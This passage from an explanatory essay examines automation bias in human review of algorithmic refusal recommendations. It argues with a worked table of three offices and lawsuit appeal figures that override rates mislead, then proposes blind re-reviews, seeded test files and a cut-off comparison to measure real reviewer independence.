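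De-Arteaga and colleagues cite experiments in which people who had to answer for their decisions showed less automation bias. But the Kentucky and election results suggest that people who fear blame may follow a recommendation more closely. The effect of accountability probably depends on whether people have to answer for how they reached a decision or only for how it turned out. A reviewer has a reason to read the file if her manager asks what she found in it, but a reason to agree with the system if her manager asks only why she ignored it.

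### What a low override rate does and doesn't show

A low override rate could mean that staff rubber-stamp recommendations, as critics often argue, or that the system is accurate, as an organisation might say.

In the example office, 800 of the 1,000 applicants have odds below 35%, so the system recommends refusing them. According to the office's records, reviewers who saw no score would approve 80 of these applicants. Suppose that reviewers who see the recommendations approve only 16, all from among those 80. The override rate is then 2%, and 64 people who would have been approved without a score are refused, probably in favor of applicants with higher scores.

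The table compares this office (B) with two others that also have 800 recommendations to refuse.

| Office | Would approve without the recommendation | Overrides | Override rate | Overrides for people they would have approved anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 16 | 2% | 16 |
| B | 80 | 16 | 2% | 16 |
| C | 80 | 80 | 10% | 8 |

A and B have the same override rate, but A's reviewers kept 80% of the approvals they would have made themselves, while B's kept only 20%. C has the highest override rate and approved as many people as it would have without recommendations. But its reviewers overrode the recommendations almost at random, and they refused 72 of the 80 people they would otherwise have approved. A target for overrides would therefore be no better than a target for agreement, since reviewers could meet it without reading anything.

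The SCHUFA finding that low scores nearly always led to refusals would have the same weakness if the score predicted approval. In the example office, reviewers refused 99 of the 100 applicants in the bottom decile before anyone saw a score.

Appeal figures can also mislead. The families suing UnitedHealth allege that more than 90% of appealed refusals were overturned, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 refusals, that would mean 20 appeals and at least 18 reversals. If accurate, these figures would be alarming, but they wouldn't show that 90% of all refusals were wrong, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. They also wouldn't show that the other 9,980 patients were satisfied, since many may have been too ill to appeal.

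A better check is to have a second reviewer reread a random sample of the recommended refusals that the first reviewer accepted, without seeing the recommendation or the first decision. In a sample of 100, she would probably approve about eight applicants in office B and at most one in office A. Careful reviewers sometimes disagree even when neither has seen a recommendation, so the office also needs to know how often that happens. It could measure this by withholding the score from both reviewers in a random set of cases.

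The office could also test whether reviewers notice mistakes by giving them closed files with some deliberately wrong recommendations. This would not affect any applicant, but reviewers who know it is a test may read more carefully than usual. Records of how long they normally spend on each file would help the office judge whether they had time to read it.

The Kentucky method needs no extra reviews. With a cut-off of 35%, the system recommends refusing an applicant with odds of 34% but not one with 36%, though the two are almost the same. Suppose the office looks at 50 applicants just below the cut-off and 50 just above it, and finds that it approved 10% of the first group and 40% of the second. The 30-point gap has a margin of error of about 16 points, so it is unlikely to be chance, and it is far too large to be explained by a two-point difference in odds. If nothing else changes at 35%,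 the recommendation is determining the outcome in many of these cases, even if the screen labels it non-binding.
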